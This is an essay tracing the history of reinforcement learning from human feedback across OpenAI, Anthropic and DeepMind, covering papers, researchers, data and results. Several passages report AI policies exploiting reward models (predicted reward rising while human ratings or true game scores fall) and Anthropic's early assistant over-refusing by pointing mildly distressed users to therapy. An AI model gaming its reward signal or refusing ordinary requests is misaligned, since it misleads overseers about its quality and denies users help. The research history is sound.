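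During one overnight training run, a programming error flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model therefore kept writing fluent English but was trained to produce the text that contractors would like least. Contractors had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

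In their 2019 paper, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI diagnosed what had gone wrong and said they planned to collect judgements in batches from then on, keeping the reward model fixed while the policy trained.

### Training the contractors

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) lists him as team lead. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan introduced him as having run OpenAI's language model alignment team.

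The new project used models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, up to about nine times the size of the 2019 model, and trained them only on Reddit posts. News was a poor test because copying an article's opening sentences already produced a good summary. Each policy started from a model already fine-tuned to summarise by supervised learning, and the KL penalty penalised drift from that model.

Most of the new effort went into choosing and training the people who made the comparisons. The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, then hired a few contractors and discussed disagreements with them before writing instructions for a larger group. New contractors went through paid training, in which they were sometimes told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often were not kept on.

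During the main work, contractors wrote down what they took each summary to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then marked which summary they preferred, and how confidently, on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could compare contractors. Contractors also had a chat room for questions, office hours, and occasional video calls about disagreements.

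On a test set of comparisons, contractors agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues estimate that the contractors' rate across all the training data was about 73%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because contractors then chose among four summaries, where guessing gives 25% agreement, rather than between two, where it gives 50%. A more useful comparison is with how often researchers agreed with each other, a rate the contractors fell far short of in 2019 but matched in 2020.

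The summaries also improved. Contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times that size trained only by supervised fine-tuning. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better, winning about 65% of the time even after a correction for its longer summaries. Contractors gave the top score of 7 to 45% of its summaries and 23% of the human-written ones. The human summaries were a modest standard, though, because Reddit users had written them for their own posts, without being asked to summarise well for strangers.

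The experiment also leaves open whether a model learns more from comparisons than from good examples. The contractors spent thousands of hours on comparisons, and the researchers could not afford to have them spend as long writing excellent summaries for a supervised model to imitate. The supervised models in the test learned instead from whatever summaries Reddit users had written.

Stiennon and colleagues also measured how far the policy drifts as the KL penalty gets weaker. With one of the 1.3-billion-parameter reward models, they found:

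| Weight of the KL penalty ($\beta$) | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8 |
| 0.07 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 19.0 |

Halving the weight increased the drift fivefold. A little optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, but with much more, the contractors liked them less and less while the predicted score kept rising.

The researchers also used the reward model without reinforcement learning, by drawing $N$ summaries from the supervised model and keeping the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of this method from the supervised model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, which is 3.2 for 64 summaries and only 5.2 for 512. The final policies trained with PPO had much higher divergences, of 14 and 18. Picking the best of $N$ samples is easier to set up than PPO, but it requires generating $N$ summaries for each one it returns.

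Christiano writes that this follow-up refined the result until it seemed ready for production. Reinforcement learning for the larger model still took a lot of computing, about 320 days on a single graphics processor or the equivalent spread across many.

### From summaries to instructions

Some of Christiano's team started applying the method to OpenAI's products. That effort became a separate team, and Ryan Lowe eventually led it. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theoretical work. Jan Leike, who had co-written the 2017 paper with him while at DeepMind, took over his team. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) names Lowe and Leike as the leads of the project that produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to do what users ask.

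GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which often isn't what a user wants. When asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 replied with more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 learned from them by supervised fine-tuning. This dataset had about 13,000 prompts.
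2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned from the rankings. This took about 33,000 prompts.
3. PPO trained the model from the first stage to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty. This used about 31,000 prompts from customers and no new human labels.

About 40 contractors did the labelling, after a test of how well they handled sensitive requests. They ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The reward model's loss is the average over all of them:

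$$\text{loss}(r) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer of a pair, $y_l$ the worse one, and $\sigma$ the function that turns a gap in scores into a probability, as in the 2017 formula. When the researchers shuffled all these comparisons together, the reward model overfitted, doing well on its training data but worse on anything new, because the same answer appeared in several comparisons, up to eight in a ranking of nine. Processing each ranking as one unit solved the problem and reduced computation, since the model had to score each answer only once.

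The result that drew the most attention was that contractors preferred the answers of the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, contractors preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and still 71% of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 carefully chosen examples to help it follow instructions. Training the largest InstructGPT model by reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

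These comparisons measured usefulness on requests like those of OpenAI's customers, so they don't show that the small model knew as much as the large one. They also combine the effects of all three training stages. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time to a model of the same size that had gone through only the first stage, which better indicates what the reward model and PPO added. People who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the labellers who had supplied it, so the model had not merely learned its own labellers' preferences.

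InstructGPT also made things up less often. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, it did so in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The claims about TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, are less consistent. In the first version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues say in the introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers "about twice as often", but they call the gains small in the results. In the conference version, they make only the safer claim that it gave such answers more often.

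After the reinforcement learning, the models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension tests, SQuAD and DROP, on the HellaSwag test of everyday reasoning, and in translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an alignment tax and worried that a high tax would lead people to use more capable models that were less likely to do what users want.

Their remedy was to mix some of the original training back in. The policy then maximises

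$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}\Big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

where $\rho$ is the model from the first stage and $D_{\text{pretrain}}$ is the kind of text on which GPT-3 first learned. The new term, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text well. This reduced the losses on every test and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, but DROP, SQuAD and translation remained below it. A stronger KL penalty was no substitute: it cost a good deal of reward, and the scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

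### What an outsider could reuse

The three projects left very different materials behind for other labs.

| | GPT-2 experiments (2019) | Reddit summaries (2020) | InstructGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Fully described | Fully described | Fully described |
| Training settings | Printed | Printed for each model size | Printed, with many in an appendix |
| Code | Training code for a small model, with judgements collected in advance | Code for running the 1.3-billion-parameter models | No training code |
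| Human judgements | Some of the labels | 64,832 comparisons and the ratings used for evaluation | None |
| Labeller instructions | Full text | Excerpts and scoring guides | In an appendix |
| What stayed inside | The system for collecting judgements during training; the large trained models | The training code; the website on which contractors worked | Customers' prompts; contractors' answers and rankings; the trained models |

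OpenAI kept describing the algorithm in full, but by 2022 it no longer released the data. The comparisons it published in 2020 were its most useful release for outsiders, because they had taken thousands of hours of labour and anyone could train a reward model on them. However, they covered only summaries, and more than half of the summarized posts came from a single Reddit forum about relationships.

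The papers also describe what failed, which could save outsiders months of work. Ziegler and colleagues report that they could not get the policy and the reward model to share one network, because they had at most 60,000 human judgements for training the reward model and two million episodes for training the policy. They had also tried asking contractors for ratings from 1 to 10, but the contractors used the scale differently and their standards drifted. Stiennon and colleagues report that leaving out their less reliable contractors did not help, and that keeping even low-confidence answers was better than discarding them.

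The written instructions covered only part of what contractors needed to learn. In 2019 contractors also learned from sets of 50 to 100 examples that the researchers had answered, and Scale AI ran its own checks, which customers did not see. In 2020 the researchers told contractors that they would learn to weigh a summary's different qualities against each other through practice and feedback. Another lab could copy the instructions, but it would still need researchers with the time and judgement to give that feedback.

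The prompts were probably the most valuable thing OpenAI didn't release in 2022. OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, which lets developers send text to a model from their own programs. Few people sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors had to write the first ones. Once an early InstructGPT was available, customers supplied real requests by using it in the API's testing area, where OpenAI told them it might train on what they typed.

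Public data was a poor replacement for customers' requests, so a lab without customers could have reproduced the algorithm and still trained its model on the wrong tasks. The researchers trained one version of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Public collections favour tasks that a program can grade, such as classification, while about 57% of what customers asked for was open-ended writing and brainstorming.

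### What is known about ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eight months after the first version of the InstructGPT paper. Christiano, who had left OpenAI almost two years before the release, wrote that he thought John Schulman's team built ChatGPT. This is plausible, but his belief doesn't confirm it. Schulman was at least close to the work, since he had led the paper that introduced PPO and is one of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors.

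The evidence on how OpenAI trained the models most closely related to ChatGPT is second-hand. It comes from commenters on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* who cite OpenAI's index of its models. According to them, OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on the outputs that human reviewers had rated highest. It then trained text-davinci-003 with PPO against a reward model, the method described for InstructGPT, and released it only days before ChatGPT. One commenter adds that the two models may also have differed in their original training data, in which case comparing them would not isolate the effect of RLHF.

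ChatGPT needed different training data from InstructGPT because it had to hold conversations with the public. Chat made up only 8.4% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT's reward model.

People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. Habryka argued that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved significantly, and that the free, simple chat window and the public's ignorance of how good language models had already become mattered more than RLHF. He had seen comparisons in which text-davinci-003 was only modestly better than its predecessor, and he thought supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

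Habryka later cited the erratic behaviour of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, as a sign of what happens without RLHF, but he was relying on another commentator's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. According to a further reply, Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 did not, even though that model had no RLHF either, so careless training could explain the difference. Christiano's case is somewhat stronger on the quality of the average answer. But a company releasing a chatbot to millions of people also has to worry about its worst answers, and the comparisons he cites provide little evidence about those.

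### Which handovers needed particular people

The 2018 move to language models depended on Irving more for its timing and scale than for its central idea, since Christiano had already planned the same step and tried it once. Irving had the conviction to build a team around it after a discouraging prototype. The 2017 paper explained how to fit a reward model but gave no reason to believe the method was worth a year of engineering on language models.

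OpenAI probably lost little knowledge when Irving left, because six of the eight people who wrote the 2019 paper co-wrote the 2020 one. The other two, Irving and Tom Brown, appear in its acknowledgements, Irving for guidance on earlier versions of the project. The plan for the next step was in print, so another team could have followed it if it was willing to spend as much time with its contractors. But OpenAI's team did not have to work from the paper, so its success does not show that a paper alone would have been enough for another team.

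Lowe's move into production is a better test, because it brought in many new people. Only four of InstructGPT's 20 authors had worked on the 2020 paper: Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu, Lowe and Christiano. Ouyang and colleagues repeatedly say that they follow the earlier papers, both in using PPO and in working closely with contractors, so most of the method had been written down. But newcomers could also ask someone who had done it before, because Ouyang, Wu and Lowe were primary authors. An outside team would have found it harder to replace the customers and access to GPT-3 than any of these people.

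When Leike arrived in 2021, OpenAI had been using RLHF on language models for years, and work on the product had begun before Christiano left, so OpenAI did not need him to bring the method from DeepMind. He already knew it when he took over the team. He had helped to write the 2017 paper while at DeepMind, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge his comments on their 2019 paper.

The step from InstructGPT to ChatGPT probably depended least on particular researchers. By March 2022 OpenAI had published the three training stages, the formulas and the approximate amounts of data, so a competitor with a similarly strong language model could have started from them. It would still have had to hire contractors and find out what people wanted to ask a chatbot. Schulman's colleagues had a head start on both, and the people who had trained InstructGPT worked at the same company.

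## Whether Anthropic's version came with its founders

Anthropic is the clearest case for the view that RLHF spread with researchers, because people who had developed the method at OpenAI founded the company. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown co-wrote both the 2017 paper on robots and games and the 2019 paper on language models. According to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, Amodei left OpenAI over differences in vision and co-founded Anthropic. The company published its first paper on training an assistant in December 2021 and its first on RLHF in April 2022.

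Those facts alone prove little, since any company founded by former OpenAI staff would include people who had worked at OpenAI. The more useful questions are who did the work, what they changed, and how much of it an outsider could have learned from OpenAI's papers by then.

### What the founders knew

Amodei had the longest record. The reference list of *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023) also lists him as an author of a 2018 paper, with Leike and Irving, about learning Atari games from preferences and demonstrations, and of OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries. Those bring his total to four RLHF papers in four years. A third person, Amanda Askell, was an author of the InstructGPT paper, in which Ouyang and colleagues note that she did the work at OpenAI and had since moved to Anthropic.

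More of Anthropic's researchers had worked at OpenAI on things other than RLHF. Eight of the 2021 paper's 22 authors had co-written OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3: Amodei, Brown, Askell, Jack Clark, Tom Henighan, Jared Kaplan, Ben Mann and Sam McCandlish. Others may have worked at OpenAI without appearing on that paper. Only Amodei, Brown and Askell had also co-written OpenAI's main RLHF papers. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka described Anthropic and OpenAI as having largely the same employees. This is fair for Anthropic's leaders, but much less so for people with experience of RLHF, who made up three of the 2022 paper's 31 authors.

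The founders may also have brought a plan to apply RLHF to larger language models. In a recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, Amodei said the whole reason for scaling up language models was that "the models weren't smart enough to do RLHF on top of". Chris Olah, another co-founder, added that the safety team Amodei had started at OpenAI also did the scaling work to forecast AI trends, so that others would take the team and its concerns seriously. Amodei agreed, so RLHF was one of at least two reasons for the scaling work.

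The earlier experiments fit Amodei's account. Christiano's 2017 prototype with a small language model looked unpromising, and the 2019 model learned a cheerful style but mostly copied its summaries from the source text. If Amodei remembers correctly, he left OpenAI convinced that large language models and RLHF belonged together. An outsider would have had to work that out from the papers. But he was speaking years later, and he has an interest in presenting the race to larger models as safety work.

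### A first assistant without reinforcement learning

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to build a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Because human feedback is complex and costly to use, they first tested how well simpler methods worked on models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The simplest method was a prompt, a 4,600-word text by Kaplan and Catherine Olsson with 14 fictional conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. A language model given this text before a user's question tends to continue in the same manner. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often refused such requests. On coding tests, the prompt worsened the small models' results but improved those of the two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters.

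A long prompt takes up space and costs computing time with every question. Askell and colleagues therefore trained a copy of the model to behave as if it had already read the prompt, a technique they called context distillation. The training minimises

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the copy. The original model reads the prompt and then predicts each word of the other text. The copy must make the same predictions without the prompt.

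Context distillation trains a model to predict text as if it had just read the prompt, which ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt would not do. For example, a model that has just read the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Fine-tuning on that list makes the model treat such lists as more probable, but doesn't lead it to predict that a new text will begin with 64. Distillation lost little in practice, as contractors preferred the model with the actual prompt about 53% of the time.

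Askell and colleagues then compared training reward models, which they called preference models, with training a model to imitate good answers. They took their loss function from Christiano and colleagues. Reward models did much better than imitation on three tasks where answers can be better or worse by degrees. The two methods did about equally well on six tasks where answers are only right or wrong, such as whether a program passes its tests. This supports using comparisons to train a general assistant, because most replies to a request for advice are not simply right or wrong.

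One of the three graded tasks used comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI had released in 2020. So Anthropic relied on OpenAI's published data even though it employed several former OpenAI researchers.

The paper's most original contribution to RLHF was a method that needed fewer human judgements. Before training a reward model on the small datasets for the final tasks, Askell and colleagues trained it on millions of pairs drawn from votes on Stack Exchange answers and Reddit comments, and from Wikipedia edits that other editors had reversed as vandalism. They called this step preference model pre-training. It helped most when few human comparisons were available, and at 500 comparisons it helped only models with more than about a billion parameters.

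The researchers changed the format of the public data by splitting each pair of ranked answers into two separate judgements. If answer A had beaten answer B, the model was trained to score A labelled "good" above A labelled "bad", and B labelled "bad" above B labelled "good". Compared with training on the original rankings, this raised accuracy by an average of five percentage points when there were 500 comparisons for the final task, and by two points when there were 5,000. This is probably because a model trained on the rankings learns in detail how one website ranks answers, and then has to unlearn it.

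Anthropic's 2021 paper contains no reinforcement learning, but its interface already showed people two replies and recorded which one they chose. Askell and colleagues wrote that they expected reinforcement learning against a preference model to beat imitation on some problems. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, in turn, took the words "helpful, honest, and harmless" from the Anthropic paper, which they describe as concurrent work. Askell is an author of both papers and, according to the Anthropic one, developed that definition.

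### Adding reinforcement learning

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) completed the pipeline in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They say they follow the approach of Stiennon and colleagues. Their reinforcement learning prompts included 137,000 from crowdworkers' data and 369,000 written by a large language model.

Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. In one task they asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke the model into something harmful and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers kept the two kinds of judgement separate and collected them in three rounds:

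| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The model with the distilled prompt | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several replies (usually 16), according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, replaced about once a week | 22,000 | None |

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was more harmless, and the reverse was true. Training on a mixture of both kinds of data solved much of this problem, especially for large models.

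The conflict then reappeared in the policy, and early versions recommended therapy or professional help to anyone who expressed the slightest distress. Bai and colleagues explain that refusing is easier to learn than being helpful and already scores well for harmlessness. Their data made the problem worse because crowdworkers always continued the conversation with the more harmful reply, so the data rarely included a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. The researchers partly fixed this by training on more requests for help, and they advised others to have crowdworkers choose the better reply instead.

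Anthropic's researchers put far less effort into managing crowdworkers than OpenAI had. They picked people by the quality and variety of their writing, didn't measure whether the workers' choices matched their own, and let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, a rate that Bai and colleagues call poor, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 project. Part of the gap may come from the task, since open conversation is harder to judge than summaries. Still, Anthropic's founders did not bring OpenAI's labeller training with them, even though it was the part of OpenAI's work that an outsider would have found hardest to learn from its papers.

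#### Refreshing the data

A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy's replies get better, because its training data contains few replies that good. For about five weeks, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare replies from their newest RLHF models, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies from scratch.

Anthropic's researchers trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each to check that the improvement did not come simply from having more data. The first policy's comparisons all came from the first round, while the second's were drawn equally from all three rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy.

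The idea of collecting fresh feedback during training goes back to the 2017 paper. Ziegler and colleagues also used it in 2019, but found it fragile and decided to switch to batches. Anthropic's weekly schedule kept most of the benefit of fresh data without requiring everything to run at once. This could reflect the founders' experience, but the 2019 paper describes the problem clearly enough for any reader to learn the same lesson.

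#### Reward and drift

Bai and colleagues also found a regularity that OpenAI had not reported. For much of the training, the rise in the reward model's score was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point:

$$\text{gain in reward} \propto \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$$

They suggest an explanation. Suppose that training changes the probability of each reply $y$ by a small amount $\delta(y)$. Then

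$$\text{gain in reward} = \sum_y \delta(y)\, r(y), \qquad D_{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2} \sum_y \frac{\delta(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Doubling every change in the probabilities of a model's replies doubles the gain in reward but about quadruples the KL divergence. Suppose a model gives a good reply, worth 1 point, half the time and a bad reply, worth 0, the other half. If training raises the good reply's share from 50% to 60%, the average reward rises by 0.1 and the divergence is 0.020. At 70%, the reward has risen by 0.2 and the divergence is 0.082.

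This holds only while the changes are small, so Bai and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that most of RLHF makes modest changes to what the model already does. They suggest, more tentatively, that the pattern could help predict how far a policy must drift to reach a given reward.

The KL penalty hardly mattered in Anthropic's system. Anthropic set its weight to 0.001 and wrote that the penalty might be unnecessary. The divergence was usually below 100, which kept the deduction under 0.1 points. In OpenAI's 2020 experiments, a weight of 0.05 and a divergence of 19 gave a deduction of about 0.95.

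Bai and colleagues tested when a policy starts to exploit errors in its reward model. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of the two. The reward models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model the policies were trained against gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policies had begun to exploit it. Larger reward models were more robust to this.

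#### Results

Crowdworkers preferred the final model's replies to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because many of the writers' questions were easy and the researchers had not tried to make the model fail.

RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse at standard language tests, but its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. Even the largest InstructGPT model lost some ability at reading comprehension and translation. The two projects used different models and mostly different tests, so the results do not show that Anthropic's training was better.

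### Could Anthropic have copied InstructGPT?

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic must have started their RLHF project well before OpenAI published the InstructGPT paper in March 2022. Their own paper came out in April, and about a month was too little time to build a reinforcement learning system, collect more than 160,000 comparisons and write up the results. The weekly refreshes alone took about five weeks, after two other rounds of data collection. They had read the InstructGPT paper by April, since they discuss it and test their model on its sample prompts.

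The dates do not rule out the possibility that people at Anthropic knew roughly what OpenAI was doing months before the public did. Askell had worked on InstructGPT. Leike and Jeff Wu, who were building it, commented on a draft of Anthropic's 2021 paper. In it, Askell and colleagues also thank Christiano for discussions.

If they did, they still made different choices:

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant | Was Anthropic's choice in print by the end of 2021? |
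|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning on contractors' answers | Context distillation | Yes, in its own 2021 paper |
| Human judgements | Rankings of four to nine replies | Choices between two replies | Yes, in OpenAI's 2017 and 2020 papers |
| Reward model | 6 billion parameters | Up to 52 billion, with pre-training on public preferences | The pre-training, in its own 2021 paper |
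| Harmful requests | Helpfulness took priority in training | Separate harmlessness data | Not in OpenAI's RLHF papers |
| Source of comparisons | Mostly the supervised models | Several kinds of model, with weekly updates in the last round | The general idea, in OpenAI's 2017 and 2019 papers |
| Reinforcement learning | PPO with a KL penalty | PPO with a very weak KL penalty | Yes, apart from the low weight |
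| Protecting other skills | Mixed in some of the original training text | No such mixing | Yes, in OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers |

Anthropic therefore inherited the core of the method: the loss function, the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty. Anyone could have read about these in OpenAI's papers by 2020. Anthropic added the distilled prompt, the pre-training on public preferences, the harmlessness data and a more systematic use of fresh comparisons.

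Shared arbitrary choices are good evidence that two methods are connected, and Bai and colleagues point one out. They used the reward model's score directly as the reward, although they saw "no good reason" to do so and thought it might be better to punish bad replies more heavily. For simplicity, they followed earlier work, citing the 2020 OpenAI paper. This shows where the choice came from, but an outsider could have copied it from the same paper. A shared detail that OpenAI had never published would be stronger evidence that people who moved from OpenAI brought the method with them, but neither Anthropic paper reveals one.

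### Who built the pipeline

Two or three people with the right experience cannot build such a system alone. The 2022 paper's contribution list describes who did what:

| Person | Earlier OpenAI work on RLHF | Main role in Anthropic's 2022 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Jared Kaplan | No RLHF papers | Conceived and led the project; wrote the paper |
| Yuntao Bai | No RLHF papers | Ran most of the RLHF experiments |
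| Andy Jones and Kamal Ndousse | No RLHF papers | Built the reinforcement learning infrastructure and implemented PPO |
| Ben Mann | No RLHF papers | Led the design of the system for collecting feedback |
| Dario Amodei | Papers of 2017, 2018, 2019 and 2020 | Advised; led the building and testing of the reinforcement learning infrastructure |
| Tom Brown | Papers of 2017 and 2019 | Led engineering, including the stability and design of the reinforcement learning systems |
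| Amanda Askell | InstructGPT | Designed evaluations; improved data collection |

Newcomers to RLHF led the project, wrote the code and ran the experiments. But Amodei and Brown led the work on reinforcement learning, where previous experience should help most. This fits the prediction that someone who moved from another lab would do important parts of the work, although a contribution list cannot show how long the others would have taken without them.

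Their experience had limits. Bai and colleagues write that "we do not have much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models" and report that some training runs were unstable. Amodei and Brown had left OpenAI before it finished InstructGPT, and the largest model in the RLHF papers they had co-written was far smaller than Anthropic's largest.

Anthropic also got feedback on a draft of its 2022 paper from Christiano, Leike, Wu and Jacob Hilton, who all co-wrote the InstructGPT paper and never joined Anthropic's project. Their comments came too late to explain how Anthropic's pipeline began, but they show that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still exchanging advice after the founders left.

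The founders' main influence was probably on how early Anthropic took up RLHF. They already believed in the method and had the authority to commit a new company's staff and computing to it. Most of the technical content could have come from the published papers. Anthropic would not have existed without its founders, so its case cannot settle whether an ordinary lab needed someone to bring the method from another lab.

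Researchers who left OpenAI later could have changed how Anthropic used RLHF, but they cannot have brought the original pipeline. In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues still listed Leike and Schulman at OpenAI, without the note that marks Askell and Christiano as having left. Anthropic published its RLHF results the following month, and by December it was using the same process to train the helpful models that *Constitutional AI* (2022) starts from.

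## Whether DeepMind's Sparrow depended on a researcher from OpenAI

DeepMind presented Sparrow in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sparrow is a chatbot, trained with RLHF, that can search the web and show the passage supporting an answer. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) lists 34 authors, all at DeepMind. Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's team for fine-tuning language models, is listed last, the position that usually marks a senior supervisor.

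DeepMind may therefore have got RLHF for language models from Irving. But three of its researchers had co-written the 2017 paper, and the lab kept working with human feedback, so it may not have needed anyone to bring it the method.

### When Irving moved

Irving probably moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in late 2019 or in 2020. He gave a talk about OpenAI's safety work, *Safety at OpenAI*, on 24 April 2019, so he had presumably not left by then. Christiano says in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that Irving left after his team had finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano was leading the team by the time of OpenAI's 2020 paper on summaries.

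In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving recalls leading the Reflection Team at OpenAI and then the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind. The DeepMind team worked on the safety of language models and on broader questions about future AI, according to a profile by LawZero, an AI safety organisation. Jan Leike, the most prominent of DeepMind's authors on human feedback, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, where he was running Christiano's old team in 2021.

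### What DeepMind had done by then

DeepMind's researchers followed up the 2017 paper with two more in 2018, one of them written with researchers at OpenAI. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) lists four authors at DeepMind and two at OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Irving. Irving had therefore worked on human feedback with DeepMind's researchers before he joined them.

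The Atari paper addressed a weakness of the 2017 method. An agent that begins by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so people have only aimless clips to compare. Ibarz and colleagues first had the agent imitate recordings of an expert game tester, then trained it against a reward model fitted to as many as 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made the comparisons using the game's true score.

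About 1,000 comparisons were enough for the agents to beat pure imitation in seven of nine games, and they became better than humans at Pong and Enduro. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent must explore for a long time before it scores, agents trained on comparisons without demonstrations made no progress.

Feedback from people often trained agents less well than feedback from the program. People tended to prefer clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and agents then got stuck repeating that behaviour. Human comparisons gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong.

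Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when feedback stops, by freezing the finished reward model from a successful run and training a new agent against it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour to which the reward model wrongly gave high reward. They saw no lasting problem of this kind when they kept adding new comparisons during training.

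The agents in these experiments learned by deep Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible action, instead of the actor-critic algorithm used in 2017. Deep Q-learning worked about as well, so DeepMind's researchers knew by 2018 that they could change the reinforcement learning algorithm and keep the rest of the method.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a long-term plan for applying the method to harder tasks. The plan assumes that, for many tasks people care about, judging a result is easier than producing it.

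Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for results too complex for a person to judge unaided. People first train an agent $A_1$ on a narrow task. $A_1$ then helps them judge the work of a more capable agent, $A_2$, which helps them judge $A_3$, and so on. If the task is to write a fantasy novel, the assisting agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate from one agent to the next.

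The novel was only a thought experiment, and neither 2018 paper reports training a language model. DeepMind's group knew RLHF well and was thinking about written work, but its published results were about games. The group may have tried language models without publishing anything, as Christiano and Radford did at OpenAI in 2017.

Hardly any of these people worked on DeepMind's later language systems. None of the six people who wrote the 2018 plan is an author of Sparrow, and Irving is the only author of the Atari paper who is. Tobias Pohlen, another author of the Atari paper, helped with the software that ran Sparrow's language models. Vlad Firoiu, Jonathan Uesato and Iason Gabriel, who all worked on Sparrow, had given detailed comments on the plan.

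### GopherCite

Before Sparrow, DeepMind used RLHF on a language model in a system called GopherCite. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) built it from Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. GopherCite sends a question to Google Search, reads the results, and gives an answer with a quotation as evidence. A constraint on text generation ensures that the quotation matches the source word for word.

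The researchers had no collection of good examples of such answers, so they showed Gopher a few and had it write tens of thousands of candidates. Contractors rated these, and the researchers used the best ones for supervised fine-tuning of Gopher. The contractors then compared pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on 33,242 pairs. They also trained it to predict whether an answer was both plausible and supported by its quotation.

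Reinforcement learning came next, with A2C and a KL penalty. The researchers minimised a weighted sum of two quantities:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{A2C}} + \alpha\, D_{KL}$$

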